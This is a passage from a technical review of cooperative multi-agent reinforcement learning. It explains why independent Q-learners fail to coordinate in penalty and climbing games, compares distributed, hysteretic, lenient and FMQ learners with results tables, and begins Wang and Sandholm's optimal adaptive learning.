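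Agent 2 goes back to $a$, and the agents match in each of the next seven rounds. Agent 1's estimate for the matching state recovers slowly, while its estimate for opting in falls towards that low value, to 8.9, 8.0, 7.3, 6.8, 6.4, 6.1 and 5.9. Agent 1 then starts to opt out because of the one earlier mismatch.

Agent 1 now enters the matching state only when it explores. It needs seven more visits, all of them matches, before it again rates opting in above opting out. If it picks a random action 5 per cent of the time, it opts in about once in 40 rounds, so these visits take about 280 rounds. Rare visits also slow learning at the beginning, because the agents get little practice at matching.

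Continued exploration can also make the risky branch look worse than the safe one even if agent 1's estimates are exact. A partner that has settled on $a$ but chooses at random 10 per cent of the time will play $a$ 95 per cent of the time. At $k=-100$ the matching state is then worth 4.5 to agent 1, less than the 6 from the safe branch. The risky branch is worth more only if the partner explores less than about 7 per cent of the time. Matignon and colleagues used 5 per cent, and plain Q-learners still ended on the safe branch in 94 per cent of trials at $k=-100$, but never at $k=0$.

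Matignon and colleagues say that agents that end on the safe branch have coordinated on a suboptimal Nash equilibrium. This is true only if agent 2 would randomise in the matching state, for instance by flipping a coin. If agent 2 would always play $a$ there, agent 1 could raise the reward from 6 to 10 by entering that state and playing $a$ too. The equilibrium worth 7 in the climbing game is harder to escape, because neither agent can improve on it alone. In Boutilier's game, a wrong or outdated estimate of agent 2's behaviour is enough to keep agent 1 on the safe branch.

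### Settling the choice with a convention

Boutilier's earlier work on multiagent decision processes offers a direct solution, a convention based on lexicographic ordering. The designer fixes an order for the agents and an order for each agent's actions. In every state, each agent finds all the optimal joint actions and keeps those in which the first agent's action comes earliest. If several remain, it compares them by the next agent's action, and so on. Each agent then plays its part of the joint action that remains.

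In the matching state, the optimal joint actions are $(a,a)$ and $(b,b)$. If $a$ comes before $b$, both agents choose $a$. They match every time, so the matching state is worth 10 and agent 1 should opt in however large the penalty is.

The order of the agents matters when they must choose different actions. Suppose the optimal joint actions are $(a,b)$ and $(b,a)$. If both agents rank agent 1 first, they select $(a,b)$. If each ranks itself first, each plays $a$ and expects the other to play $b$, so they end up with $(a,a)$, which is not optimal.

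Agents that follow a convention don't need to communicate during play, but they must share a good deal of knowledge beforehand. They must know who the other agents are, use the same names for actions and apply the same two orderings. They must also agree on which joint actions are optimal, because lexicographic ordering only settles which known optimum to choose. Agreeing is easy if they all know the game and harder if they are learning it. If one agent estimates the two matches at 10.0 and 9.9 and the other estimates them at 9.9 and 10.0, neither sees a tie to break, and they choose different actions.

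### Putting a value on future coordination

Agents without a convention may still learn to coordinate after a few failures. Boutilier (1999), in *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems*, shows how agents can account for this when deciding whether to face a coordination problem. Value iteration solves the Bellman equation by applying its right-hand side repeatedly. Boutilier extends it by adding the state of the agents' coordination mechanism to the state of the game. The mechanism is whatever rule the agents use to reach agreement, and its state records how far they have got.

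Suppose each agent chooses at random in the matching state until they match, and both repeat the successful action from then on. The mechanism has two states, "not yet matched" and "matched". Let $\delta$ be the discount factor from one round to the next. Once the agents have matched, they earn 10 every round, worth $10/(1-\delta)$ in total. If they have not, and they keep opting in until they do, the value $U$ of their position satisfies

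$$U = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{10}{1-\delta} + \frac{1}{2}\,(k + \delta U), \qquad\text{so}\qquad U = \frac{10/(1-\delta) + k}{2-\delta}.$$

Opting out forever is worth $6/(1-\delta)$. Opting in is therefore better when $\delta > (2-k)/(6-k)$. This threshold is 0.33 with no penalty, 0.75 with a penalty of −10 and 0.96 with a penalty of −100. If the agents considered only one round, opting out would be better in all three cases, because they begin with only a 50 per cent chance of matching.

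On average, the agents mismatch once before they first match. With a penalty of −100, they score 106 points less in that mismatch than if they had opted out. They then gain 4 points over opting out in every later round, so they need about 27 rounds to recover the loss. With a penalty of −10, they need only four.

Boutilier's method requires each agent to know the game's rewards and transitions, to know which coordination mechanism its partners use, and to track the mechanism's state. In this game an agent can track the state from the reward alone, because the reward depends on whether the agents matched, but in other games it may need to observe its partners' actions. The enlarged state space can also become a burden. If ten states each need their own two-valued record, every state of the game has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ versions. Boutilier also illustrates the benefits of generalising a mechanism,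 so that agents can apply an agreement from one coordination problem to similar ones.

Chalkiadakis and Boutilier extend the same reasoning to agents that do not know the game or their partners' strategies. Each agent holds a belief state $b$, consisting of probabilities over possible games and partner strategies, the current state and any relevant history. It values an action by

$$Q(a_i,b) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r + \gamma V(b') \,\big|\, a_i, b\,\big],$$

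where $b'$ is the belief state after the agent has seen the reward, the next state and the other agents' actions. An action can thus be worth taking because it teaches the agent something or because it changes what a partner will do later. The exact calculation is generally infeasible, so their agents look only one step ahead or sample a few possible games.

Chalkiadakis and Boutilier's results in the penalty game cast doubt on judging learners only by whether they reach the optimum. With noisy rewards and an average penalty of −20, Claus and Boutilier's optimistic and combined exploration rules reached an optimal equilibrium in nearly all of 30 runs. At a discount factor of 0.95, the Bayesian agents that sampled possible games did so in 25 runs, and those that looked one step ahead in only 14. Both kinds of Bayesian agent still earned more discounted reward than the non-Bayesian learners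 because they incurred fewer penalties. When the average penalty was −100, Bayesian agents with good prior information about the rewards settled on the equilibrium worth 2 in most runs and still earned more than the non-Bayesian learners. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier accept that pursuing the optimum regardless of early losses may be justified if only the long-run average reward matters, because early losses do not affect that average.

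### Why an independent learner's world is not Markovian

An independent learner has neither a convention nor a record of how far coordination has progressed. Laurent, Matignon and Le Fort-Piat argue that the learner's world is not Markovian, meaning that the probabilities of what happens next can depend on earlier events as well as on the current state and the learner's action.

That condition fails for an independent learner because its partners also learn from the past. As Matignon and colleagues explain, earlier play influences the partners' choices, and these in turn influence the transitions when the agents return to a state. If $h$ is the history of play, agent $i$ faces the transition probabilities

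$$\Pr(s' \mid s, a_i, h) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s, h)\, P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}).$$

Suppose agent 1 plays $a$ in the matching state and agent 2 explores 5 per cent of the time. They match with probability 97.5 per cent if agent 2 has learned from earlier rounds to favour $a$, but only 2.5 per cent if it has learned to favour $b$. Agent 1 sees the same state and takes the same action in both cases.

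This is a stronger objection than non-stationarity. A learning partner's behaviour depends on the agent's own past actions, whereas a machine that wears out on a fixed schedule is non-stationary even if its behaviour at any given time doesn't depend on what its user did before. Adding the partner's value estimates and exploration rate to the state would restore the Markov property, but an independent learner cannot observe them. Boutilier's enlarged state similarly restores the property when the agents share a known mechanism, because it records everything about past play that affects their next choices.

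The convergence proof for single-agent Q-learning therefore doesn't apply, because it requires fixed rewards and transition probabilities so that each estimate has a single value to converge to. Trying every action infinitely often doesn't make those rewards and probabilities fixed.

The agent may also have no optimal policy that depends only on the current state. For example, if its partner repeats whichever action last produced a match, the agent does best in the matching state by remembering that action and repeating it too.

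Independent learners can still succeed, as they do in Boutilier's game without a penalty, but a guarantee for them needs a different proof or a different algorithm. More of the single-agent theory applies to joint-action learners, because the reward and transition probabilities for a complete joint action stay the same however the partners learn. Joint-action learners can therefore learn the optimal joint-action values by ordinary Q-learning, provided they try every joint action in every state infinitely often. They still have to agree on which optimal joint action to play.

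## Learners that discount disappointing rewards

An ordinary Q-learner gives penalties as much weight as good rewards when it updates its estimate of an action. In a common-interest game this is often a mistake, because the penalty may come from a partner's exploration. Several algorithms for independent learners therefore use an optimistic update, which gives disappointing rewards less weight than good ones. The most extreme of these algorithms provably reaches an optimal equilibrium in games without randomness. In games with randomness, an agent also has to judge whether a low reward came from its partner or from chance, and the algorithms differ mainly in how they do this.

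### Distributed Q-learning

In the algorithm of Lauer and Riedmiller (2000), in *An Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, each agent assumes that its partners will do their best. It raises an estimate when new evidence exceeds it and never lowers one:

$$Q_i(s,a_i) \leftarrow \max\big\{Q_i(s,a_i),\; r + \gamma \max_b Q_i(s',b)\big\}.$$

In a matrix game, the estimate is the highest reward that has followed the action. In the climbing game, agent 1's estimates for its three actions rise to 11, 7 and 5, and agent 2's rise to 11, 7 and 6, no matter how often the agents receive −30.

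Lauer and Riedmiller's guarantee covers common-interest games with deterministic rewards and transitions. The agents must keep trying every joint action in every state, and their estimates must start low. The target for agent $i$'s estimate is the value of its action when the partners reply as well as possible:

$$M_i(s,a_i) = \max_{a_{-i}} Q^*(s,a_i,a_{-i}),$$

where $Q^*$ gives the optimal values of joint actions. An estimate that starts below this target cannot overshoot it, because no joint action produces evidence above its own optimal value. Whenever the partners happen to make their best reply, the estimate comes within $\gamma$ times the largest remaining shortfall in the next state. Since $\gamma$ is below 1, repeated visits shrink all the shortfalls to zero.

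Agents with correct estimates can still fail to coordinate. In the penalty game, actions 1 and 3 both reach an estimate of 10, so agents that break the tie separately mismatch half the time. Lauer and Riedmiller solve this by letting an agent change its policy in a state only when its highest estimate there improves, and then only to the action it has just taken. If all agents start with the same values, their highest estimates improve at the same moment because they see the same evidence, so they all adopt their parts of the same joint action. Once the agents have received 10 for both playing action 1, a later 10 for both playing action 3 does not raise their highest estimates, and they stay with action 1. The rule works like a convention formed during play, so the agents do not need to agree on an order of agents or actions beforehand.

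In *Hysteretic Q-Learning*, Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat tested the optimistic update without this rule in 3,000 trials of each game. The agents found the optimum in 95.8 per cent of trials in the climbing game but in only 50.6 per cent in the penalty game with $k=-100$, about what coin flips would give. In their 2012 survey, Matignon and colleagues reported 100 per cent in both games with the rule.

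The algorithm also tolerates constant exploration. A partner's exploratory move can cause a penalty, but the penalty cannot lower an estimate or change a policy, so the agents do not need to reduce their exploration on a careful schedule.

### Why noise breaks the guarantee

Kapetanakis and Kudenko devised two noisy versions of the climbing game. In the partly noisy version, both agents playing action 2 brings 14 or 0 with equal probability, instead of a certain 7. In the fully noisy version, every joint action has two equally likely rewards:

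| | Agent 2 plays 1 | Agent 2 plays 2 | Agent 2 plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays 1 | 12 or 10 | 5 or −65 | 8 or −8 |
| Agent 1 plays 2 | 5 or −65 | 14 or 0 | 12 or 0 |
| Agent 1 plays 3 | 5 or −5 | 5 or −5 | 10 or 0 |

The average rewards in the partly noisy game are the payoffs of the ordinary climbing game, so the optimal joint policy is still both agents playing action 1. But a distributed Q-learner stores only the best reward it has received for each action. These are 14 for action 2 and 11 for action 1, so it chooses action 2, which earns 7 on average. Further play cannot correct the error because the estimate never falls. Matignon and colleagues found that these learners reached the optimum in only 7 per cent of trials, probably those in which the agents received 11 first and never received 14.

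Random transitions cause the same problem. In one of Wei and Luke's games, the first joint action determines the chance of reaching a state where the agents can earn 10. The chance is 50 per cent if both play action 1, 40 per cent if both play action 3, and 30 per cent or zero otherwise. Each action sometimes leads to that state, so a learner that keeps only the best outcome for each action gives all three the same value. Distributed Q-learning solved this game in 23 per cent of 10,000 runs and ordinary Q-learning in 53 per cent.

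*Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Lauer and Riedmiller, 2004) presents a different method for games with random outcomes. As Matignon and colleagues describe it, each agent keeps a list of values, one for each joint action. If all agents choose the same position in their lists, each can learn the value of that joint action without knowing what the others did. The method is proven to converge, but the lists grow as fast as a table of joint actions. Lauer and Riedmiller also developed a version with shorter lists, which Matignon and colleagues still considered hard to apply to games with many states.

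### Hysteretic Q-learning

Hysteretic Q-learning, which Matignon and colleagues introduced in 2007, lets agents learn from disappointments slowly. It uses one step size for increases and a smaller one for decreases. With $\delta = r + \gamma \max_b Q_i(s',b) - Q_i(s,a_i)$, the update is

$$Q_i(s,a_i) \leftarrow \begin{cases} Q_i(s,a_i) + \alpha\delta & \text{if } \delta \ge 0,\\ Q_i(s,a_i) + \beta\delta & \text{if } \delta < 0,\end{cases} \qquad \beta < \alpha.$$

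Setting $\beta = \alpha$ gives ordinary Q-learning, and setting $\beta = 0$ means the agent never lowers an estimate. Matignon and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.01$ in most of their tests. With these rates, if an agent values action 1 in the climbing game at 11 and then receives −30, its estimate falls to 10.6, compared with 6.9 in ordinary Q-learning.

Against a partner that chooses at random, the estimate settles around the point where the average upward and downward corrections cancel out. Agent 1's action 1 brings 11, −30 or 0 with equal probability, so its estimate $q$ satisfies

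$$\alpha(11-q) = \beta\big[(q+30) + q\big].$$

When $\beta$ is a tenth of $\alpha$, this becomes $11 - q = 0.2q + 3$, so $q = 6.67$. The same calculation gives 4.76 for action 2 and 4.17 for action 3. Using two step sizes therefore ranks the optimal action first, whereas ordinary averaging ranks the three actions in the opposite order. Agent 2's values are 6.67, 3.33 and 5.42, so it also favours action 1.

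The reversal depends on $\beta/\alpha$, the ratio of the two step sizes. Agent 1 ranks action 1 highest only if this ratio is below 1/5, and agent 2 only if it is below 1/7. Larger penalties require a smaller ratio. If the penalty were −100 instead of −30, a ratio of 1/10 would give action 1 a value of only 0.83, well below that of action 3.

Noisy rewards require a larger ratio of $\beta$ to $\alpha$. Suppose two agents in the partly noisy climbing game have settled on action 2 and receive 14 or 0 each round. With a ratio of one tenth, their estimate of action 2's value balances at about 12.7, where $14 - q = 0.1q$, although the true average is 7. To value action 2 below the 11 that action 1 can earn, they need a $\beta$ above three-elevenths of $\alpha$. But to favour action 1 against a random partner, they need a $\beta$ below a seventh of $\alpha$, so no fixed ratio meets both conditions.

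Hysteretic learners can still succeed if they settle on action 1 early, because trying action 2 alone then brings −30. At a ratio of one tenth, agent 1 starts with a slight preference for action 1 against a random partner, 6.67 to 6.13. This probably explains why Matignon and colleagues found that these learners reached the optimum in 82 per cent of trials, rather than in all or none. Wei and Luke's tuning also reflects the conflict. With an upward step size of 0.1, they chose a downward step size of 0.0001 for the ordinary climbing game and 0.01 for the partly noisy one.

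The 2007 experiments included a task in which two robots hold the ends of a table and try to keep a rolling ball in the centre. Each robot chooses among 15 heights, and the ball's position and speed give 5,000 states. A central Q-learner stores 1,125,000 values for this task, while each independent learner stores 75,000. Matignon and colleagues found that, over 5,000 attempts, hysteretic learners earned as much as the central learner. Ordinary independent learners did slightly worse, and distributed Q-learners improved very slowly.

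### Lenient learning

Lenient learners start out very optimistic and become less so as they gain experience. Panait, Sullivan and Luke (2013) argue in *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning* that early low rewards mostly come from actions the partner will soon abandon, so an agent loses little by ignoring them. Once both agents have largely settled on an action, each should count every reward so that its estimate approaches the true average.

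In Wei and Luke's version for matrix games, each action has its own temperature $T(a)$, which starts at 50 and falls by 0.5 per cent every time the agent chooses that action. A reward at or above the current estimate always changes the estimate in the ordinary way. A lower reward does so only with probability

$$1 - e^{-1/(\theta T(a))},$$

where $\theta$ sets how forgiving the agent is. At $\theta = 1$, an agent takes notice of 2 per cent of low rewards at first, about 10 per cent after choosing the action 320 times, and 63 per cent after 780 times. A larger $\theta$ makes the agent forgiving for longer.

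Separate temperatures matter because an agent that has rarely tried an action has had little chance to see it paired with a good reply. Panait and colleagues followed a pair of learners in the fully noisy climbing game. Both agents first valued action 2 at about 14 and chose it often, which lowered its temperature. As they began to count its zero rewards, its estimated value fell, and they tried other actions. Action 1 was still at a high temperature, so its good rewards raised its estimated value while many of its penalties had no effect. Both agents moved to action 1 and ended with accurate estimates of its value.

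Over ten sets of 1,000 runs, Panait and colleagues' learners found an optimal joint action in 99.2 per cent of runs in the climbing game, 100 per cent in the penalty game with $k=-10$, 99.9 per cent in the partly noisy climbing game and 93.5 per cent in the fully noisy one.

Games with several states create a further difficulty. Agents pass through early states more often than later ones, so early actions could lose their leniency before the agents have learned to coordinate further on. Wei and Luke therefore mix some of the next state's average temperature, $\bar T(s')$, into that of the current action:

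$$T(s,a) \leftarrow 0.995\,\big[0.9\,T(s,a) + 0.1\,\bar T(s')\big].$$

If the game ends after the action, the temperature falls by 0.5 per cent. This rule can cool an early state as well as warm it. Wei and Luke expected that allowing only warming would work better, but success in the game with random transitions fell from 73 to 8 per cent, and they found no conclusive explanation.

The temperature also controls exploration. Agents choose actions by Boltzmann exploration until the average temperature in a state falls below 2, then always choose the action with the highest estimate. Wei and Luke added this cutoff to prevent numerical overflow, but found that it also helped agents keep good policies. Without it, some pairs in the fully noisy climbing game found the optimum and then lost it, because continued exploration brought penalties after the agents had stopped ignoring them.

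Lenient learning also depends on the starting estimates, because a lenient agent ignores most rewards below its current estimate. An estimate that starts too high stays there until the temperature has fallen and the agent is no longer lenient. In the climbing game, success dropped quickly when the starting estimates exceeded about 10. Wei and Luke normally start every estimate at the lowest possible reward, which the agents must know in advance. The alternative is to start from each action's first reward, but in a noisy game that reward may be unusually high.

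The success of lenient learning also depends on how the partner learns. When Wei and Luke paired a lenient learner with an ordinary Q-learner in the climbing game, the pair found the optimum in 27 of 10,000 runs, compared with 9,999 for two lenient learners. A hysteretic partner was no better, at 7 runs, although Wei and Luke did not tune the partners for these pairings. A lenient learner and a distributed Q-learner succeeded in 9,933 runs, but in only 56 when the game was partly noisy.

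### Counting how often the best reward appears

Kapetanakis and Kudenko took another approach, which leaves the Q-learning update alone and changes how agents choose actions. Their method, frequency maximum Q-value or FMQ, scores each action by

$$E(a) = Q(a) + c\,F(a)\,R_{\max}(a),$$

where $R_{\max}(a)$ is the highest reward the action has brought, $F(a)$ is the fraction of the times the agent chose the action that brought this reward, and $c$ is a weight. The agents apply Boltzmann exploration to these scores.

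The frequency helps an agent tell a reliable high reward from a lucky one. Suppose $c = 10$ in the partly noisy climbing game. If two agents have settled on action 1, they always receive 11, so action 1 scores $11 + 10 \times 1 \times 11 = 121$. If they have settled on action 2, they receive 14 only half the time, so action 2 scores $7 + 10 \times 0.5 \times 14 = 77$. Action 1 correctly scores higher, since its average reward is 11 and that of action 2 is 7.

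In the fully noisy game, the best reward for action 1 also appears only half the time. The score for action 1 falls to $11 + 10 \times 0.5 \times 12 = 71$, below the 77 for action 2. FMQ ranks the two actions in the wrong order for any $c$ above 4. Panait and colleagues tuned FMQ extensively, but it still found the optimum in only about 40 per cent of runs.

FMQ also needs a carefully chosen exploration schedule. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, in *A study of FMQ heuristic in cooperative multi-agent games*, found that with a constant exploration rate of 10 per cent, FMQ solved even the ordinary climbing game only 23 per cent of the time. Failures begin when an agent has chosen action 1 many times before its partner first matches it. If the reward of 11 first arrives on the hundredth try, that reward's frequency is only 1 per cent, so the agent has little reason to repeat the action.

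Their recursive version resets the frequency to 1 whenever an action brings a new highest reward, and then adjusts it gradually:

$$F(a) \leftarrow \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r > R_{\max}(a),\\ (1-\alpha_f)F(a) + \alpha_f & \text{if } r = R_{\max}(a),\\ (1-\alpha_f)F(a) & \text{if } r < R_{\max}(a).\end{cases}$$

It also replaces the weight $c$ with a score that lies between the average and the best reward:

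$$E(a) = (1-F(a))\,Q(a) + F(a)\,R_{\max}(a).$$

An agent is therefore fully optimistic about an action just after a new record. If the partner keeps matching it in a deterministic game, the frequency and the optimism both stay at 1. If the record was a fluke, the score falls back towards the average. As in Lauer and Riedmiller's method, an agent also keeps its policy until another action scores higher.

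Once the agents have settled on action 1 in the fully noisy game, the new score ranks the actions correctly, at about 11.5 for action 1 and 10.5 for action 2. But they must first settle on action 1, and every mismatch along the way lowers its frequency. In 2008 Matignon and colleagues reported success in 35 per cent of trials with $\alpha_f = 0.05$. Their 2012 tests used 0.01 and succeeded in 58 per cent. The frequency halves after about 14 disappointing rewards in a row at 0.05 and about 69 at 0.01, so the partner has longer to respond when the value is smaller.

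Both versions of FMQ apply only to matrix games. A later extension, Swing between Optimistic or Neutral, handles games with several states and adds a second frequency that accounts for rewards beyond the immediate one.

### The 2012 comparison

Matignon and colleagues compared ordinary, distributed and hysteretic Q-learning with recursive FMQ and WoLF-PHC. WoLF-PHC, short for "win or learn fast policy hill-climbing", adjusts an explicit policy slowly when it is doing better than the agent's average past policy and quickly when it is doing worse. For the matrix games they tuned each method's exploration by trial and error and ran 500 trials of 1,000 to 5,000 rounds. A trial counted as a success if the agents' preferred actions at the end formed an optimal joint action. The table gives the percentage of successes, with a dash for combinations they did not test:

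| Game | Ordinary | Distributed | WoLF-PHC | Hysteretic | Recursive FMQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, k = 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Penalty, k = −100 | 97 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Climbing | 16 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Partly noisy climbing | – | 7 | – | 82 | 100 |
| Fully noisy climbing | – | – | – | 0 | 58 |

Reacting cautiously to a partner's exploration helps WoLF-PHC keep a policy that already does well. It can still fail to coordinate because it values actions by their average rewards, which favour the safe actions in these games.

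Matignon and colleagues left lenient learning out of their 2012 comparison because they found it too difficult to tune and understood its results to be equivalent to FMQ's. Panait and colleagues' results contradict the second reason, since lenient learning succeeded 93.5 per cent of the time in the fully noisy game, against about 40 per cent for FMQ. Wei and Luke later included both methods, tuned every method for every game and ran each 10,000 times. In the fully noisy climbing game, lenient learning succeeded in 90 per cent of runs, the multi-state extension of recursive FMQ in 87 per cent, FMQ and distributed Q-learning each in 39 per cent, and hysteretic Q-learning in 26 per cent. Hysteretic Q-learning's success rate was zero in the 2012 comparison, so tuning accounts for part of the difference between methods.

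#### From two to five agents

Matignon and colleagues extended the penalty game to teams of $n$ agents. When every agent plays action 1 or action 3, the agents receive 10 if at least half play action 1, but −100 if fewer than half do. They receive 2 for a safe combination, in which at least half play action 2 and the others play action 3. In the noisy version, the safe combination gives 12 or 6 with equal probability.

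Without noise, every method succeeded in at least 91 per cent of trials for teams of two to five. With noise, the success rates were as follows:

| Agents | Ordinary | Distributed | WoLF-PHC | Hysteretic | Recursive FMQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 0 | 86 | 99 | 99 |
| 3 | 98 | 0 | 87 | 98 | 99 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 92 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 56 | 94 |

Distributed Q-learning fails at every team size because the safe combination can yield 12, which exceeds the optimal combination's 10. The noisy version is also harder for the other methods because the safe combination averages 9 instead of 2, so the agents must detect a one-point difference despite the noise and one another's exploration. Hysteretic learners did better with five agents than with four, probably because Matignon and colleagues chose a new exploration schedule for each team size.

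#### Boutilier's game

In Boutilier's game, every method explored at a constant 5 per cent per agent, over 200 trials of 10,000 plays each. The safe reward was 7, or 14 and 0 in the noisy version. The percentages of trials that ended with the agents matching were:

| Version | Ordinary | Distributed | WoLF-PHC | Hysteretic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| k = −100 | 6 | 100 | 8 | 100 |
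| Noisy, k = 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Noisy, k = −100 | 12 | 0 | 14 | 39 |

Distributed Q-learners again choose the safe branch for its occasional reward of 14, even when a mismatch carries no penalty. For the noisy version, Matignon and colleagues raised the hysteretic learners' downward step size from a tenth to half of the upward one. This lowered their estimate of the safe reward from 12.7 to 9.3, below the 10 for a match. But a partner that has learned to match still mismatches 2.5 per cent of the time through exploration. At $k=-100$, this lowers the estimate for matching to about 8.6, so the safe branch looks better even to agents that have learned to coordinate.

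Every method Wei and Luke tested on the game succeeded in at least 9,996 of 10,000 runs. Their version had a penalty of only −10, a safe reward of 5 and no noise.

#### Pursuit tasks

The pursuit tasks are closer to robotics. In one, two predators chase a randomly moving prey on a 10-by-10 grid whose edges wrap around. To capture it, one predator must move onto the prey's square while the other stands still beside it. A capture earns the predators 10, but they lose 50 if they collide or if one attacks without support. Each predator's move goes wrong 20 per cent of the time.

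After 10,000 training periods of 1,000 steps, hysteretic learners and WoLF-PHC made about 40 captures per 1,000 steps, and distributed Q-learners about 25. Ordinary Q-learners made the fewest captures and received the fewest penalties. Over the last 1,000 test periods, distributed Q-learners received 6,109 penalties and hysteretic learners 3,333. The number of captures alone makes distributed Q-learning look better than it is, because at these rates a distributed pair earns about 250 points per period from captures but loses about 305 in penalties. A hysteretic pair has a net gain of more than 200 points per period.

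In the other task, four predators must surround a prey on a 7-by-7 grid, and each sees only the rough direction and distance of the others. With this limited view, the same observation leads to different outcomes, and distributed Q-learners failed. Ordinary and hysteretic learners both began to capture the prey after about 5,000 periods, and the ordinary learners then improved faster. WoLF-PHC had the best average, but only three of its five runs succeeded, reaching about 100 captures per period, while the other two made none.

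Matignon and colleagues reported the opposite order on a similar task in their 2007 paper. Ordinary Q-learners had not learned even a mediocre strategy after 10 million steps, while hysteretic learners reached about 115 captures per 1,000 steps. An important difference is that the 2007 task rewarded each predator separately, so the agents were not playing a common-interest game. With only five runs per method in 2012, neither result settles which method suits such tasks better.

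Matignon and colleagues also simulated a surface with 270 actuators, each a separate learner, that together push an object to a goal. After 300 attempts, ordinary Q-learners needed about 20 steps to reach the goal, compared with three for the best policy without noise, and touched a penalised edge about four times per attempt. Hysteretic learners needed about as many steps but touched the edges more often. At most 16 actuators affect the object at any moment, so the large number of agents was less of an obstacle than it might seem.

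### Sensitivity to exploration schedules

The wide range of results for ordinary Q-learning in the penalty game with $k=-100$ came from how fast exploration faded. Matignon and colleagues started the temperature at 5,000 and multiplied it by a fixed factor after each of 3,000 rounds. Over 1,000 trials per setting, the agents found an optimum as follows:

| Factor per round | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
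|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success (%) | 0 | 62 | 84 | 97 | 73 |

At a cooling factor of 0.9, the temperature drops below 1 after about 80 rounds, before the agents have learned to match. Slower cooling helps as long as the temperature can still fall far enough before the trial ends. At 0.998, the temperature is still about 12 at the end, higher than any reward in the game, so the agents are still exploring heavily. The starting temperature mattered much less. Lowering it from 5,000 to 100 at a factor of 0.995 changed the success rate by less than one percentage point.

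Hysteretic learners share this sensitivity, and their best downward step size also depends on how much their partners explore. More exploration produces more accidental penalties, so the learners need to be more optimistic. Distributed Q-learning and recursive FMQ avoid most of the problem because they work with constant exploration, provided the agents explore enough to find the optimal joint action at least once. Matignon and colleagues therefore recommend distributed Q-learning for deterministic games, but they found no method that could handle every source of failure at once.

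### Versions with neural networks

Between 2017 and 2019, researchers applied these ideas to deep Q-networks, which estimate action values with a neural network instead of a table. Hysteretic learning needed little change, since a network can also learn more slowly from disappointing outcomes. Lenient learning was harder to adapt because it needs a temperature for every state and action, and an agent that sees images may never see exactly the same state twice. Palmer (2020), in *Independent Learning Approaches*, grouped similar observations so they could share a temperature.

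Tuning takes more work at this scale. Palmer notes that good settings for lenient learning rarely carry over from one task to another, and each trial of new settings requires training another network. Hysteretic learning has fewer settings to choose, so it takes less work to tune, but it is less robust to noise.

Theory has lagged behind experiments. Panait and colleagues left open what could be proved about lenient learning, and Lauer and Riedmiller's first guarantee covers only deterministic games. Donmez and colleagues' 2026 proof extends beyond deterministic games but guarantees only an approximate equilibrium.

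## Optimal adaptive learning: the first guarantee of reaching the best equilibrium

The guarantee that Lauer and Riedmiller proved in 2000 applies only to games without randomness. Wang and Sandholm removed that restriction in *Reinforcement Learning to Play an Optimal Nash Equilibrium in Team Markov Games* (2002). Their algorithm, optimal adaptive learning, was the first proven to converge to an optimal equilibrium in any common-interest stochastic game with finitely many states and actions.

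The agents are joint-action learners. Each one estimates the game's rewards and transitions from experience and uses these estimates to calculate the values of joint actions. It then decides which joint actions count as optimal in the current state and uses recent play to coordinate with its partners on one of them.

### Ties that noisy agents cannot see

Wang and Sandholm allow each agent to receive its own noisy version of the shared reward, so that only the expected rewards are equal. A tie-breaking convention can then fail even if every agent applies it correctly. Suppose that in the penalty game each agent receives 10 plus a separate random error whenever the two match on action 1 or action 3. As in Boutilier's game, each agent's estimates for the two matches then differ slightly, so it doesn't see the tie and plays its part of the match it rates higher. If the errors are symmetric and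 the agents have tried both matches equally often, they disagree half the time. Even after a million trials, when the averages may differ by only a thousandth, the agents still disagree half the time about which is higher.

The solution is a tolerance $\varepsilon_t$. An agent treats joint action $a$ as optimal in state $s$ if

$$Q_t(s,a) \ge \max_b Q_t(s,b) - \varepsilon_t.$$

Suppose that no estimate is wrong by more than $e$, and that the best suboptimal joint action is worth $g$ less than the optimum. Two optimal joint actions can then appear up to $2e$ apart, while a suboptimal one appears at least $g-2e$ below the top. The agent therefore picks out exactly the optimal joint actions if

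$$2e \le \varepsilon_t < g - 2e.$$

The agents don't know $g$, so the tolerance has to fall towards zero, but more slowly than the error. Let $N$ be the smallest number of times the agents have tried any joint action in any state. Wang and Sandholm show that the error is eventually at most a constant times $\sqrt{\log\log N / N}$. A tolerance proportional to $N^{-1/4}$ shrinks slowly enough. Ignoring constants, the error bound is 0.39 times the tolerance at $N=100$ and 0.05 times the tolerance at $N=1{,}000{,}000$.

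Once every agent has found the same set of optimal joint actions, the agents could again use a convention to choose one. Wang and Sandholm instead have the agents learn which optimum to play, because a designer may be unable or unwilling to impose a convention.

### The virtual game

In each state, an agent builds a virtual game that pays 1 for every joint action within the tolerance and 0 for all others. Wang and Sandholm illustrate this with three agents who have three actions each:

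| Joint actions | How many | Reward | Virtual reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agents choose the same action | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| All three choose different actions | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Exactly two choose the same action | 18 | −20 | 0 |

The game has three optimal equilibria worth 10 and six worse ones worth 5, because an agent that switches alone from any of these outcomes brings everyone −20. Every action earns an average of −11.1 against random partners, so averaging does not cause the difficulty. The agents have trouble because the worse equilibria are easier to reach. From (1, 1, 2), agent 3 can switch to action 1 and bring everyone 10. But agents 1 and 2 each face one partner playing 1 and another playing 2, so their best reply is action 3, which brings everyone 5. If the agents start at random, and one randomly chosen agent switches to its best reply whenever exactly two agree, they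 end up with 5 two-thirds of the time.

The virtual game removes the reason to stay at a worse equilibrium. At (1, 2, 3) the virtual reward is 0, and it remains 0 if any one agent switches, so every action is an equally good reply for each agent. If agent 2 happens to switch to action 1, agent 3's best reply is also action 1, and the agents reach an optimum.

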